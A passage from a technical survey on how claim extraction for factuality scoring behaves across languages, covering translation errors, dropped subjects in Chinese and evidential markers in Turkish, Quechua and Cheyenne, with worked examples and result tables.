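| Arabic | 14.2% | 4.9% | 0.35 |

Multiplying these ratios by the annotators' totals gives roughly 1,020 extractions in English, 940 in Chinese and 640 in German. People found more facts in German than in Chinese, but the program extracted far fewer from the German. The languages where a program extracts fewer claims may therefore not be the ones where people find fewer facts, and any score that rewards high counts would have penalised German.

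Kotnis and colleagues attribute the low German scores to verbs that split in two, with a prefix moving to the end of the clause. MILIE labels unbroken stretches of text, so it can't extract such a verb in one piece. For Arabic, they point to verbs that come before the subject and to subjects and objects that form part of the verb.

The available evidence suggests that the program fails in Japanese because of syntax rather than errors in dividing unspaced text into words. Chinese also has no spaces between words, yet programs trained on English do better in Chinese than in German or Arabic. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Open Information Extraction with Linguistic Feature Projection* (2023), Ma, Kotnis and colleagues report that MILIE had an F1 score of 28.6% in English, while its scores in Japanese were 0% with one underlying language model and 1.5% with another. They then altered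 the English training sentences to make them more like Japanese.

Replacing some of the English words with Japanese ones left the score at 0.04%. Putting the English words into Japanese order raised it to 3.5%. Combining both changes and adding Japanese case markers, small words that show whether a noun is the subject or the object, raised it to 10.6%. If unfamiliar words were the main obstacle, switching to Japanese vocabulary should have helped more than switching to Japanese word order. However, Ma and colleagues didn't test the effect of word segmentation separately. BenchIE accepts only exact matches, so one misplaced word boundary can make a correct extraction count as an error.

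These results have limited relevance to current fact-checking. Both programs build on small language models from 2019 and 2020, and they copy stretches of a sentence instead of writing new text. A large language model can restate a Japanese sentence with its parts in any order.

Kotnis and colleagues also found translation errors in test data, a problem that applies more widely. Earlier researchers had used Google Translate to produce Spanish and Portuguese versions of another English benchmark, CaRB. Native speakers checked a random sample of 100 sentences and judged that around 70% had an inaccurate translation of either the sentence or its extractions. In one sentence, a character attempts to phone the sheriff, but the Spanish translation reads something like "attempts of telephone of the sheriff". The translation lost the verb, and with it the fact an annotator would have recorded. Machine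 translation has improved greatly since then, but claim counts on translated text still depend partly on the quality of the translation.

### One sentence split by language models

Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, tested language models as extractors in several languages. In a pilot study, they translated ten sentences from the FActScore data and asked eight models to split them. Aya and BLOOMZ failed; Aya returned the original sentence, and BLOOMZ returned nothing. The researchers print the other six models' results for a sentence about a footballer who moved to Olympique Alès in 2003 and to Stade Brestois in 2004. The table gives the number of claims in each list, including lists from a version of Gemma 7B, Google's small open model, that the researchers later fine-tuned for the task.

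| Extractor | English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini Pro | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma 7B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma 7B, fine-tuned | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Grammar doesn't explain why GPT-4's counts differ between the languages. All three of its lists include the same four claims, which give each move with and without its year. In English and Spanish, GPT-4 added that each club is a team, and in English it also added that the moves came in consecutive years. It could have written these extra claims in Arabic too. The researchers ran each test once, with a setting that makes output vary between runs, so a second run might have given different counts.

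The additions would still affect a score. Suppose the model that wrote the biography had invented both moves. The two clubs are real, so two of the seven English claims would be true, giving a factual precision of 0.29. The Spanish list would score 0.33 and the Arabic list would score 0.

The smaller models' claim counts don't reflect the quality of their claims. Before fine-tuning, Gemma produced four claims in every language, but all four Arabic claims were the same fragment, "moved to Olympic". Judged by totals alone, Gemma would look more consistent than GPT-4. Mistral and Llama 2 produced more claims in Arabic than in English because they broke the sentence into fragments that aren't complete claims, such as "Stade Brestois in 2004".

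### Extraction errors in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali

The main experiment used text that models had written directly in each language. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 each wrote 100 biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. Vu and colleagues chose these languages because they have plentiful, moderate and scarce training data, respectively. The subjects came from several world regions and ranged from famous to obscure. The researchers sampled about 200 sentences per language and counted the errors three extractors made on them.

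Three models extracted the claims. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were prompted with a few examples, while Gemma was fine-tuned on 42,000 sentences paired with their claims. This training data came from FActScore's English annotations, translated with Google Translate into eight languages, including the three in the test.

They distinguished six main types of error. Two make the list of claims too short, because a claim still needs splitting or the list omits information from the sentence. Two make it too long, because a claim is too fragmentary to check, such as "he played", or duplicates another. The other two are claims that change the content of the sentence and claims with faulty language. The table groups the errors by their effect on the count.

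| Extractor | Language | Too few claims | Too many claims | Other errors | Errors per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Spanish | 38 | 10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| | Arabic | 35 | 3 | 13 | 0.28 |
| | Bengali | 60 | 15 | 27 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | Spanish | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| | Arabic | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.09 |
| | Bengali | 17 | 4 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 7B, fine-tuned | Spanish | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| | Arabic | 34 | 0 | 12 | 0.26 |
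| | Bengali | 29 | 4 | 6 | 0.22 |

Every extractor under-counted claims more often than it over-counted them in every language, but the effect was small with GPT-4. If each error adds or removes one claim, GPT-4 missed a net 4 claims per 100 sentences in Spanish, 3 in Arabic and 7 in Bengali. ChatGPT's English sentences in the original FActScore study averaged 4.4 claims. At a similar density, each of these shortfalls is below 2% of the claims.

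GPT-3.5 made more than twice as many errors per sentence in Bengali as in Spanish, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The gap for GPT-4 is less certain because it is based on 24 errors against 15. The fine-tuned Gemma had a slightly lower error rate in Bengali, but the difference is well within random variation and doesn't show that Bengali is easier to split.

GPT-3.5's trouble dividing Bengali sentences more likely came from too little Bengali training data than from Bengali grammar. If the grammar made sentences inherently hard to divide, a few thousand translated examples shouldn't have fixed the problem in a small model. Llama 2 is an extreme case of the same shortage. In the pilot study, its Bengali output was largely placeholders for characters missing from its vocabulary, a failure unrelated to grammar.

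This argument has limits. Gemma learned from translated English claims, so it learned to split Bengali sentences the way FActScore splits English ones. The error categories also follow English practice, so an extractor that copies it will score well even if a Bengali speaker would divide the content differently. Gemma's error rates in Spanish and Arabic are about the same as GPT-3.5's, so the training brought no general improvement.

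All three languages in the experiment allow a sentence to omit its subject, and there is no English baseline, so the experiment can't show whether that feature causes errors. It also includes no polysynthetic language and no language with Turkish-style evidentials, so the disappearance of the Bengali gap is weak evidence about either type.

Two languages can have equally low error rates when errors are judged within each language, yet still yield different claim counts for the same content. By these definitions, GPT-4's English and Arabic lists for the footballer could both pass without an error, even though one has seven claims and the other four.

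### Claims per biography

Vu and colleagues also report the average number of claims per biography, excluding refusals and irrelevant biographies. Gemini Pro's biographies averaged 79.4 claims in Spanish, 70.9 in Arabic and 58.9 in Bengali. GPT-4's averaged 81.4, 61.8 and 46.4. These differences are much larger than the extraction errors, but they reflect both how much each model wrote and how finely the extractor split it.

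Gemini's Bengali biographies had 26% fewer claims than its Spanish ones, while GPT-4's had 43% fewer. The same method split both models' text into claims, so if the splitting of Bengali were the only cause, the two drops should be about the same. At least part of the difference must come from what the models wrote or how they phrased it. GPT-4's net under-counting, less than 2% of claims, is also far too small to explain these gaps.

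The sets of biographies differ too, because the researchers chose people separately for each language. Between 60 and 72 of each 100 biographies counted as relevant. If a model refuses to write about obscure people in one language but not in another, its two averages will cover different people, and biographies of obscure people are probably shorter.

Dividing the number of claims by the length of the text doesn't solve the problem. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the length of 216 answers by Claude to the same 12 prompts in six languages. French answers averaged 266 words, 30% more than the German average of 205. Some of the difference may be additional content, but German also writes as one compound word what French expresses in several, so the number of claims per word would differ even if the content were the same. *Multilingual Hallucination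 Gaps in Large Language Models* reports average claim counts by group of languages for models from the Aya, Llama and Qwen families, but each count comes from a different set of generated texts, so the content may differ as well as the language.

Newer work hasn't filled this gap. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* penalises lists of claims that are too long or too short, using claims that people identified in news-site comments. Those comments aren't translations of one another, so the counts in the two languages aren't comparable. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* uses a much newer model, GPT-5.1, but its extractors write every claim in English.

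No published study appears to have given a current model the same sentences in several languages and counted the claims it wrote in each. A first attempt could use the annotated sentences that Friedrich and colleagues released in all six languages. Running each extractor several times would show whether a difference like GPT-4's seven claims against four is stable or due to chance.

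## Dropped subjects and objects

Many languages allow a sentence to leave out its subject, and sometimes its object, when readers can infer it from context. Linguists call the missing element a dropped argument or a zero pronoun. An extractor must detect that something is missing before it can fill in a name.

### What the verb reveals

The sentences below all state that Michael Collins became an astronaut in 1963, and none of them mentions him.

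| Language | Sentence | Word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | *En 1963 se hizo astronauta* | in 1963 became-he/she astronaut |
| Turkish | *1963'te astronot oldu* | 1963-in astronaut became-he/she |
| Chinese | *1963 nián chéngwéi yǔhángyuán* | 1963 year become astronaut |
| Japanese | *1963-nen ni uchūhikōshi ni natta* | 1963-year in astronaut to became |
| Korean | *1963-nyeon-e ujubihaengsa-ga doeeotda* | 1963-year-in astronaut became |

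In Spanish and Turkish, the form of the verb narrows down the subject. Turkish *oldu* means "he, she or it became", while *oldum* means "I became". Chinese verbs have no such endings, and Japanese and Korean endings show tense but not person. Matthew Dryer's *Expression of Pronominal Subjects* gives the Japanese sentence *tegami o yonda*, "letter (object) read", which can mean that I, we, he, she or they read the letter.

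Dryer's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures classifies 711 languages by how they normally express subjects that would be pronouns in English.

| Normal expression of the subject | Languages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An affix on the verb, as in Spanish and Turkish | 437 | 61% |
| A pronoun that is nearly always present, as in English | 82 | 12% |
| A pronoun word in a different position from noun subjects | 67 | 9% |
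| A pronoun that speakers often leave out, as in Japanese | 61 | 9% |
| A short form that attaches to various words in the clause | 32 | 5% |
| A mixture | 32 | 5% |

English belongs to a small minority of languages, concentrated in northern Europe and West Africa. The Japanese type is just as rare, but it includes Chinese and Korean, so it has very many speakers. The table covers only subjects, though Chinese and Japanese speakers also drop objects. In *typological studies of pro-drop*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, Dryer (2018) accepts that the broad categories merge languages that drop subjects freely with those that do so only under certain conditions.

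Verb endings are less useful for fact-checking than this division suggests. They are most informative in conversation, where the subject may be "I" or "you". In a biography, almost every subject is third-person singular, so a Spanish or Turkish ending rules out very little and doesn't show which of two men the sentence is about.

Speakers also drop more pronouns in conversation. Li, Chen and He (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, cite an analysis of translated dialogue in which about 26% of the English pronouns had no counterpart in the Chinese. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) puts the share of dropped pronouns at about a fifth, using data from the same source. The share is probably lower in written text. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*,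 describe a spoken Czech corpus with 84 marked gaps per 1,000 words and a written one with 25.

### From gap to claim

To turn a sentence with a dropped subject into a claim, an extractor has to detect the gap, determine whether it refers to anyone in particular, identify that person, and add the name to the claim, and it can fail in a different way at each step.

If the extractor doesn't restore the dropped subject, it writes a claim like "Became an astronaut in 1963". FActScore would probably accept this claim, because it checks every claim against Collins's Wikipedia page. A verifier that searches the web has no name to search for. A stricter extractor may drop the claim as incomplete, which lowers the number of claims. Claimify would discard the whole sentence as ambiguous if it detected the missing subject. It might not detect it, because Metropolitansky and Larson define an unclear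 reference as a word or phrase, and here the word is missing.

Missing context causes errors even in English, where sentences nearly always have a subject. Metropolitansky and Larson took claims produced by four extraction methods, added all the missing context to each, and checked both versions. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. Nobody appears to have repeated the test in a language that drops subjects.

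At the second step, a general statement can wrongly become a statement about a person. Suppose a Chinese biography of Collins contains the sentence *cóng yuèqiú shàng kěyǐ kàndào dìqiú*, word for word "from Moon on can see Earth". It correctly states that the Earth is visible from the Moon. If an extractor fills in Collins as the missing subject, it writes that Collins could see the Earth from the Moon, which is false because he stayed in orbit while the others landed.

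Li and colleagues found this error in real text. In one passage, a man who vomits after large meals to keep his weight down says that a walk round the jockeys' changing room will show "you" how widely people accept the method. The Chinese leaves out the first "you". Both models whose errors the researchers analysed, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2, took the missing word to refer to the man himself. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026) describes a Sanskrit translation system that tries to prevent such errors by telling the model to prefer impersonal wording in legal texts and sutras to an invented third-person subject. The prompts of the main claim extractors could include a similar rule.

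The third step can attach a true statement to the wrong person, which usually makes it false. If the model identifies the right person but leaves the name out of the claim, the claim is as incomplete as if the model had never detected the gap.

### Two astronauts and three gaps

Collins went into space with John Young in 1966. This short Chinese passage, invented for illustration, describes both men:

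> Kēlínsī 1966 nián hé Yáng yìqǐ jìnrù tàikōng. 1969 nián fēi wǎng yuèqiú, dàn méiyǒu dēnglù. Yáng 1972 nián dēngshàng yuèqiú. 1981 nián zhǐhuī le shǒucì hángtiān fēijī rènwu.

Word for word, the passage reads, "Collins 1966 with Young together enter space. 1969 fly to Moon, but not land. Young 1972 set-foot-on Moon. 1981 command first Space Shuttle mission."

A Chinese reader would normally take Collins as the subject of the second sentence and Young as the subject of the fourth. That gives five claims, all true:

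1. Collins went into space with Young in 1966.
2. Collins flew to the Moon in 1969.
3. Collins did not land on the Moon.
4. Young set foot on the Moon in 1972.
5. Young commanded the first Space Shuttle mission in 1981.

Claims 2, 3 and 5 depend on filling a gap. The table shows the result of three simple but mistaken strategies.

| How the extractor treats the gaps | Claims | Supported | Factual precision |
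|---|---|---|---|
| Fills them correctly | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Always uses Collins, the subject of the biography | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Always uses the last person named | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Drops every claim without a subject | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

If the extractor fills in Collins every time, it produces the false claim that he commanded the first Shuttle mission. If it fills in the last person named, claims 2 and 3 are both about Young, the wrong man, but only claim 3 counts as an error, because Young did fly to the Moon in 1969, on Apollo 10. If the extractor also added the year to claim 3, that claim would be true too, and the score would be 1.00 despite both mistakes.

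Dropping the incomplete claims leaves precision at 1.00 but removes three-fifths of the content. F1@K, which also rises with the number of supported claims, would fall from 1.00 to 0.57 with $K = 5$. Dropping claims can also hide errors. If the passage gave the wrong year for the Shuttle mission, precision would be 0.80 with the missing subjects and objects correctly recovered, but still 1.00 with the claim dropped.

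An English version of the passage would have "he" in place of each gap. Since "he" could mean Collins or Young, choosing between them is about equally hard in both languages. English makes the earlier steps easier, because the pronoun shows that there is a person to identify and distinguishes men from women and one person from several. If the Chinese passage continued with "three days later return to Earth", the gap could stand for Collins or for both men. An extractor that chose both men might write two claims instead of one, so a dropped subject can also inflate the number of claims. A Spanish verb would help, since *volvió* means that one person returned and *volvieron* means that several did.

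### Seven models on Chinese text

Li and colleagues tested models on the separate steps: finding the gaps, classifying them, identifying what they refer to, and translating the text into English. The sample was 172 Chinese documents, containing 3,607 zero pronouns, from OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which linguists have marked the gaps and what they refer to.

Automatic scoring of the translations was unreliable, so two native speakers of Chinese judged 120 sentences containing 269 gaps. They checked only whether the English handled each gap correctly. The table gives results in per cent. "Reminder" means the prompt warned the model about zero pronouns, and "marked" means the text showed where they were.

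| Model | Finding gaps (F1) | Naming the referent | Translation, plain text | Translation, reminder | Translation, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 25 | 35 | 34 | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 26 | 38 | 37 | 54 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 28 | 40 | 40 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 26 | 44 | 47 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38 | 32 | 36 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 32 | 38 | 40 | 63 |
| o4-mini | 30 | 29 | 38 | 50 | 78 |

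For the column on naming the referent, the model answered an open question about a marked gap. When it chose from a list of candidates instead, its accuracy was between 19% and 25%. Its F1 scores ranged from 5% to 38% when it had to group all the expressions that refer to the same thing.

The models were particularly weak at deciding whether a gap refers to anyone or anything. Every model except o4-mini treated nearly all gaps as referring to someone or something specific, although 45% were labeled non-referential. On those gaps, o4-mini had an F1 score of 45%, and no other model exceeded 13%. The labels exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the researchers counted a gap as non-referential whenever OntoNotes did not link it to another expression, even if it meant "I".

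In one telephone conversation, someone talks about a child who misses his uncle and has started to speak a lot. When DeepSeek-R1 translated the plain text, it attributed both things to the speaker, as in "I was just thinking of Uncle". When the gaps were marked, it wrote that the child misses his uncle. A fact-checker working from the first translation would extract the right number of claims but attribute them to the wrong person.

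### How far the Chinese results carry over

These scores don't measure claim extraction directly, and they probably overstate the problem for it. None of the seven models is current. The newest, DeepSeek-V3.2, dates from December 2025, and Li and colleagues left out the strongest reasoning models because of their cost. For naming referents and for translation, the models also received only part of each document, which may sometimes have left out the name they needed. However, widening the context from one to four sentences on each side didn't significantly change how well DeepSeek-V3.2 named referents.

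The mix of texts also differs from that of a typical factuality test. Only 94 of the 3,607 gaps come from newswire, while 1,882 come from broadcast or telephone conversations. In newswire, 93% of the gaps have a specific referent, and nearly all of these refer to someone or something already mentioned. In telephone conversations, only 47% have a specific referent, often one of the speakers.

Conversation is harder at some steps and easier at others. DeepSeek-R1 chose the right referent from a list 46% of the time in newswire and 6% in telephone conversations. But it was much better at finding the gaps in the conversations, with an F1 score of 57% against 19% in newswire, perhaps because there were more to find. On average, the seven models also translated more of the gaps correctly in telephone conversations (41%) than in newswire (27%). The newswire figure is based on only 31 gaps, though,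 and the models did better on magazine articles than on either, at 45%. None of the six genres is biography, so we can't assume that biographies would be easy.

A model may not need to identify gaps explicitly to understand a sentence. Chinese speakers understand sentences with gaps without listing what is missing. Qwen3-4B found almost none of the gaps but translated about as many correctly as DeepSeek-R1, which found the most. On plain text, then, how well a model identifies gaps seems to have little to do with how well it translates them.

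The other two translation columns suggest that it can matter. With a reminder about zero pronouns in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 gained 19 percentage points and o4-mini gained 12, while the smaller Qwen models gained nothing. Across the seven models, scores for translation with the reminder had a correlation of 0.96 with scores for finding gaps. The sample is small, and a generally stronger model would do better on both tasks. Still, the simplest way to improve an extractor for Chinese may be to state in its prompt that subjects and objects can be missing. Even with every gap marked, the best model got about a fifth of them wrong.

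Research on older systems also leaves open whether finding gaps should be a separate step. *A Probabilistic Method for Analyzing Japanese Anaphora*, by Seki, Fujii and Ishikawa, reasons that a program must detect a zero pronoun before resolving it, but combines the probabilities for both tasks in a single framework. In *CorPipe at CRAC 2026*, a model that found gaps and linked them to people in one step did slightly better on development data than a two-step version.

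Low scores may also partly reflect unfamiliar annotation rules, since a model can interpret a text correctly and still fail to mark gaps as the annotators did. Novák and colleagues organised a competition in which systems had to group all expressions for the same person or thing, including dropped ones, in 19 languages. The best version of CorPipe won with a score of 77.1. Gemma 3 27B, an open model that one team fine-tuned on the competition's data, scored 74.3. Claude Haiku 4.5, given only instructions and a few examples, scored 46.2, below the organisers' baseline of 54.5, and did notably badly on dropped arguments. Novák and colleagues add that gaps are harder to resolve in Czech than in Hungarian or Turkish because of the Czech annotation guidelines, not the grammar.

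### Restoring references in Chinese claims

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents a Chinese test set for claim extraction, the Chinese Atomic Claim Decomposition Dataset. Annotators split 500 long answers to questions into atomic claims. Software first divided each answer into sentences, which the annotators labelled as fact, opinion, instruction or other. Of the 2,907 sentences, 2,484 were factual, and these yielded 4,956 claims, or about ten per answer and two per factual sentence.

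Each claim had to make sense without its context, so the annotators had to restore references. They could see the question and the neighbouring sentences. For the models' prompts, Zhang and colleagues also chose examples that required resolving a reference or filling in an omission.

The difference between two claims per Chinese sentence and the 4.4 pieces of information per sentence that Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's English isn't evidence that Chinese yields fewer claims. The texts are different, and Zhang and colleagues excluded common knowledge. They started from Russell's logical atomism, as Wanner and colleagues did for the English prompt that split text most finely, so two methods can share a definition of a claim and still split text differently.

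The researchers compared claims from six small open models and GPT-3.5 with the annotators' claims. The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B, the best of the seven when given three examples, before and after fine-tuning on 350 of the answers. Under the looser measure, ROUGE-L, a claim counts as a match if its wording overlaps enough with an annotated one.

| Llama 3 8B | Exact match (F1) | Looser match (F1) |
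|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.2% | 19.0% |
| Three examples | 20.6% | 44.1% |
| Fine-tuned on 350 answers | 41.1% | 63.5% |

A few hundred answers were therefore enough to double the share of exact matches. Some of that gain must come from learning the annotators' phrasing, because both measures compare wording rather than meaning. The looser measure is also a poor test of whether a model restored the right subject. It requires a similarity of 0.8, so if it compares characters, a 20-character claim with the wrong three-character name would still pass at 0.85. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many claims needed a restored subject or how often the models got it wrong.

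Dividing recall by precision gives a rough ratio of extracted to annotated claims, as it did for BenchIE. On the looser measure, the ratio with three examples is 0.80 for Baichuan2-7B and 1.19 for GLM-4-9B. GPT-3.5's ratio falls from 1.17 with instructions only to 0.92 with examples. These ratios are approximate because the published scores are probably averages over answers, but they suggest that extractors can over-count or under-count claims in Chinese, depending on the model and prompt.

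Researchers could use the dataset to test directly how dropped subjects and objects affect claim counts and verdicts. A native speaker would write the missing words into the original answers, and an extractor would process both versions. Since the content would be the same, any consistent difference would come from the omissions.

### Which way the count moves

Without such a test, evaluators have to infer the likely direction of the error from the kind of text and how the extractor handles uncertainty.

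Dropped subjects should do the least harm in a biography that mentions few other people. The missing subject is usually the person the biography describes, and a verifier that consults that person's Wikipedia page can often check a claim that doesn't name them. Extractors that discard incomplete claims would produce a somewhat low count, and the undercount would be larger in answers that name the person once and then drop the subject.

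In news, history and biographies with several important people, the main risk is to precision rather than to the count. The extractor still writes one claim per statement, but some have the wrong name. A true claim usually becomes false this way, while a false one usually stays false. If $P$ is the correct factual precision, $e$ the share of claims with a wrong name and $a$ the share of those that happen to be true anyway, the measured score is roughly

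$$P' = (1-e)P + ea$$

This assumes that wrong names are equally common in true and false statements. Suppose two models are equally accurate, with $P = 0.80$, and that claims with wrong names are never true by accident. If the extractor uses a wrong name in 2% of the English claims and 10% of the Chinese ones, the scores are 0.78 and 0.72. The error rates are invented, but they show how equally truthful answers with the same number of claims could score six points apart.

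Advice and general explanations are more likely to lead to over-counting. Li and colleagues give the Chinese instruction "before entering the room, must take off shoes", which has no subject. VeriScore ignores advice, so the instruction should yield no claims. If the extractor supplies a person as the subject, the instruction becomes a factual claim that this person had to take off their shoes, and the verifier will probably find no support for it. The tested models treated nearly every gap as referring to someone or something specific, so this error is plausible, at least for models of that generation.

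A cautious extractor probably under-counts claims in transcripts and chat-like answers, because many of the dropped subjects and objects refer to speakers the text never names. An extractor that always supplies a name would count more claims but attribute many of them to the wrong people.

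## Grammatical marking of how the speaker knows

A dropped subject leaves an extractor with too little information to write a claim, whereas an evidential, such as the ending of Turkish *olmuş*, adds information about how the speaker knows something. How the extractor handles that ending affects both the number of claims and the share that are true.

### Systems with two, three and five markers

Turkish has two evidential endings for past events, usually written -DI and -mIş. The capitals stand for sounds that change to match the rest of the word, so -DI appears in both *oldu* and *geldi*. Cuzco Quechua, spoken in southern Peru, has three markers, which aren't limited to the past. Tuyuca, spoken in Colombia and Brazil, has five, which mark whether the speaker saw something, perceived it through another sense, concluded it from signs, heard it from someone else or assumes it.

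The Turkish and Tuyuca examples below come from de Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures. The Quechua examples come from Faller's fieldwork in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Cuzco Quechua* (2002).

| Language | Sentence | Word for word | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | *Ahmet geldi* | Ahmet came-DI | witnessed it |
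| | *Ahmet gelmiş* | Ahmet came-mIş | did not witness it |
| Cuzco Quechua | *Parashanmi* | it-is-raining-mi | sees it |
| | *Parashansi* | it-is-raining-si | heard it from someone |
| | *Parashanchá* | it-is-raining-chá | conjectures it |
| Tuyuca | *mũtúru bɨsɨtɨ* | motor roared-nonvisual | heard the motor |

The Tuyuca ending for senses other than sight also appears in "my stomach hurts", and it shows tense, person, number and gender as well.

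Estimates of how many languages have evidentials vary with the definition. Of the 418 languages in de Haan's sample, 237 (57%) have at least one; 166 mark only indirect evidence, meaning inference or report, and 71 mark both direct and indirect evidence. According to Simeonova and Arslan (2025), in *From Fables to Newspapers*, the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald puts the share at about a quarter, but she counts only languages with a specialised set of forms. De Haan excludes adverbs such as "reportedly" but includes auxiliary verbs, such as Dutch *moeten* in *Het moet een goede film zijn*, "It seems to be a good film", which adds most Germanic languages, though not English, to the count.

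The narrower figure better reflects the problem for claim extraction. An extractor can copy a separate word like Dutch *moeten* into a claim, much as it would copy "seems", but a Turkish ending is part of the verb that the extractor has to restate. De Haan found evidentials in only three African languages, so comparisons of English with Swahili are probably unaffected. Languages that mark both kinds of evidence cluster in the western United States, the western Amazon, the Caucasus and the Himalayan region.

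### Choosing a hedge and obeying a rule

In English, adding "reportedly" to a sentence is optional. Simeonova and Arslan describe the choice between the two Turkish endings as obligatory in the past tense. Cheyenne, an Algonquian language of Montana and Oklahoma, has a similar rule. According to *Varieties of update* (Murray, 2014), speakers with only second-hand evidence must use the reportative, the marker for hearsay, however strongly they believe what they heard.

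Someone who writes "reportedly" has chosen to add it, which suggests some doubt, whereas a Cheyenne speaker who uses the reportative may simply be following the grammar. Similarly, Faller notes that a Quechua speaker can use *-si* in "Marya is in school" while being completely convinced that Marya is there. This fits the distinction de Haan draws in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality* between evidentials, which give the kind of evidence, and epistemic modals such as "may", which give the speaker's degree of commitment.

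The separation breaks down where the grammar leaves speakers a choice. Suppose a Quechua speaker never met their grandfather and says that his name was Juan. People learn names only by hearing them, so a report is the best possible evidence, and the speaker may use *-si*, the direct marker *-mi* or neither. Faller argues that the choice between *-si* and *-mi* then depends on how certain the speaker is, or how willing to take responsibility for the statement. Much of what fact-checkers test is of this kind. For example, the best evidence anyone now has for the year NASA selected Collins is also a report.

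### One claim, two claims or none

Linguists disagree about what a reportative adds to a sentence's meaning, and the number of claims in the sentence depends on the answer. Korotkova (2019) describes two families of theory, one in which evidentials are modals like English "must" and one in which they modify the speech act, which is what the speaker does by uttering the sentence.

*The Present Perfect as an Epistemic Modal* (Izvorski, 1997) is a leading example of the modal theory and covers Bulgarian and Turkish, among other languages. On this account, an indirect evidential has the same logical force as "must" but requires the evidence to be indirect. *Collins astronot olmuş* would mean roughly "Going by what I have heard or can infer, Collins must have become an astronaut". The requirement is a presupposition, something taken for granted, so an extractor would find one claim, which is weaker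 than the plain statement that Collins became an astronaut. If the evidence was good but misleading, the sentence with "must" could be true even though Collins never became an astronaut, so a verifier that checked the plain statement would be testing a stronger claim than the writer made.

Faller rejects the modal account for the Quechua reportative because speakers can use it for content they know is false. In a conversation that Faller recorded, a woman said with *-si* that some people had left her a lot of money, then said that they hadn't left her one sol, the Peruvian currency. She was repeating their story in order to deny it. English "must" doesn't allow this, since "It must be raining, but it isn't" is a contradiction. Quechua speakers can also say "It is raining-*si*, but I don't believe it", but not "It is raining-*si*, but I was not told this".

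In Faller's analysis, *-si* therefore changes the speech act. An ordinary assertion of a proposition $p$ has a sincerity condition, which is that the speaker $s$ believes $p$. Adding *-si* replaces both the act and the condition:

$$\text{assert}(p),\ \text{Bel}(s,p) \;\longmapsto\; \text{present}(p),\ \exists s_2\,[\text{Assert}(s_2,p) \wedge s_2 \notin \{s,h\}]$$

The speaker now only presents $p$, and is sincere if someone $s_2$ other than the speaker or the hearer $h$ asserted it. Strictly speaking, the speaker therefore asserts nothing that a fact-checker could mark as false. The other two markers still produce one assertion each. With *-mi* the speaker asserts $p$ on the best possible grounds, and with *-chá* only that $p$ is possible, based on their own reasoning.

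A count of zero for *-si* seems too low in many conversations. Faller imagines someone in a windowless office who has heard that it is raining and says so, with *-si*, to a colleague about to go for a walk. The speaker means this as a warning and wants the colleague to believe it. According to Faller, the speaker in such cases makes the further point indirectly, through context. Faller also concedes that "present" isn't a standard speech act, and that accepting it might lead to accepting many more.

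In Murray's account of Cheyenne, a sentence meaning "Kathy sang, I hear" contributes two propositions, that Kathy sang and that the speaker has heard so. Only the singing is "at issue", meaning that the speaker puts it forward for the hearer to accept or reject. The information about the source is a side comment, which the hearer can't directly deny. "No, she didn't, she danced" is a normal reply, but "No, you didn't", meaning that the speaker heard no such thing, is not. Faller found the same pattern in a Quechua sentence about a woman visiting her sister.

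The Cheyenne speaker isn't committed to the singing, even though it is at issue. Murray gives a Cheyenne sentence meaning "Sandy won, they say, but I was there and she didn't". The usual English translation of the reportative is slightly too strong, because "Floyd won the race, I hear" commits an English speaker to at least the possibility that Floyd won. Pancheva and Rudin describe an emerging consensus among later theories of this type that the content is at issue but the speaker is committed only to the existence of a report. Claim-by-claim checks assume that a writer is committed to whatever the text puts forward, but these sentences put forward content without that commitment.

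| Account | Worked out for | Claims in a sentence marked as hearsay |
|---|---|---|
| Modal | Bulgarian, Turkish and others | One, weaker than the plain statement |
| Speech act | Cuzco Quechua | None asserted, one presented |
| Side comment | Cheyenne | Two, of which a hearer can directly deny one |

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Faller's claim covers only Quechua, and linguists who studied St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia, argue that its evidentials are modals. If each account is right for its own language, no single rule for counting claims will suit all of these languages.

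### Four extraction rules

An extractor has to follow some rule for handling hearsay markers, even if nobody has written it down. In the Turkish sentence *Collins Ay'da yürümüş*, "Collins walked on the Moon, apparently", the ending -mIş marks hearsay. The content is false, but someone may well have said it. Suppose this sentence appears in a text of ten sentences, each making one statement. Six are true and have no hearsay ending. The other four have the ending, and the content of two of them is false, but someone did say what each of the four reports.

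| Rule | Claims from the Moon sentence | Score for the text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bare content | Collins walked on the Moon. | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Keep the report and check only that it exists | It is reported that Collins walked on the Moon. | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Drop reported sentences | None | 6/6 = 1.00 |
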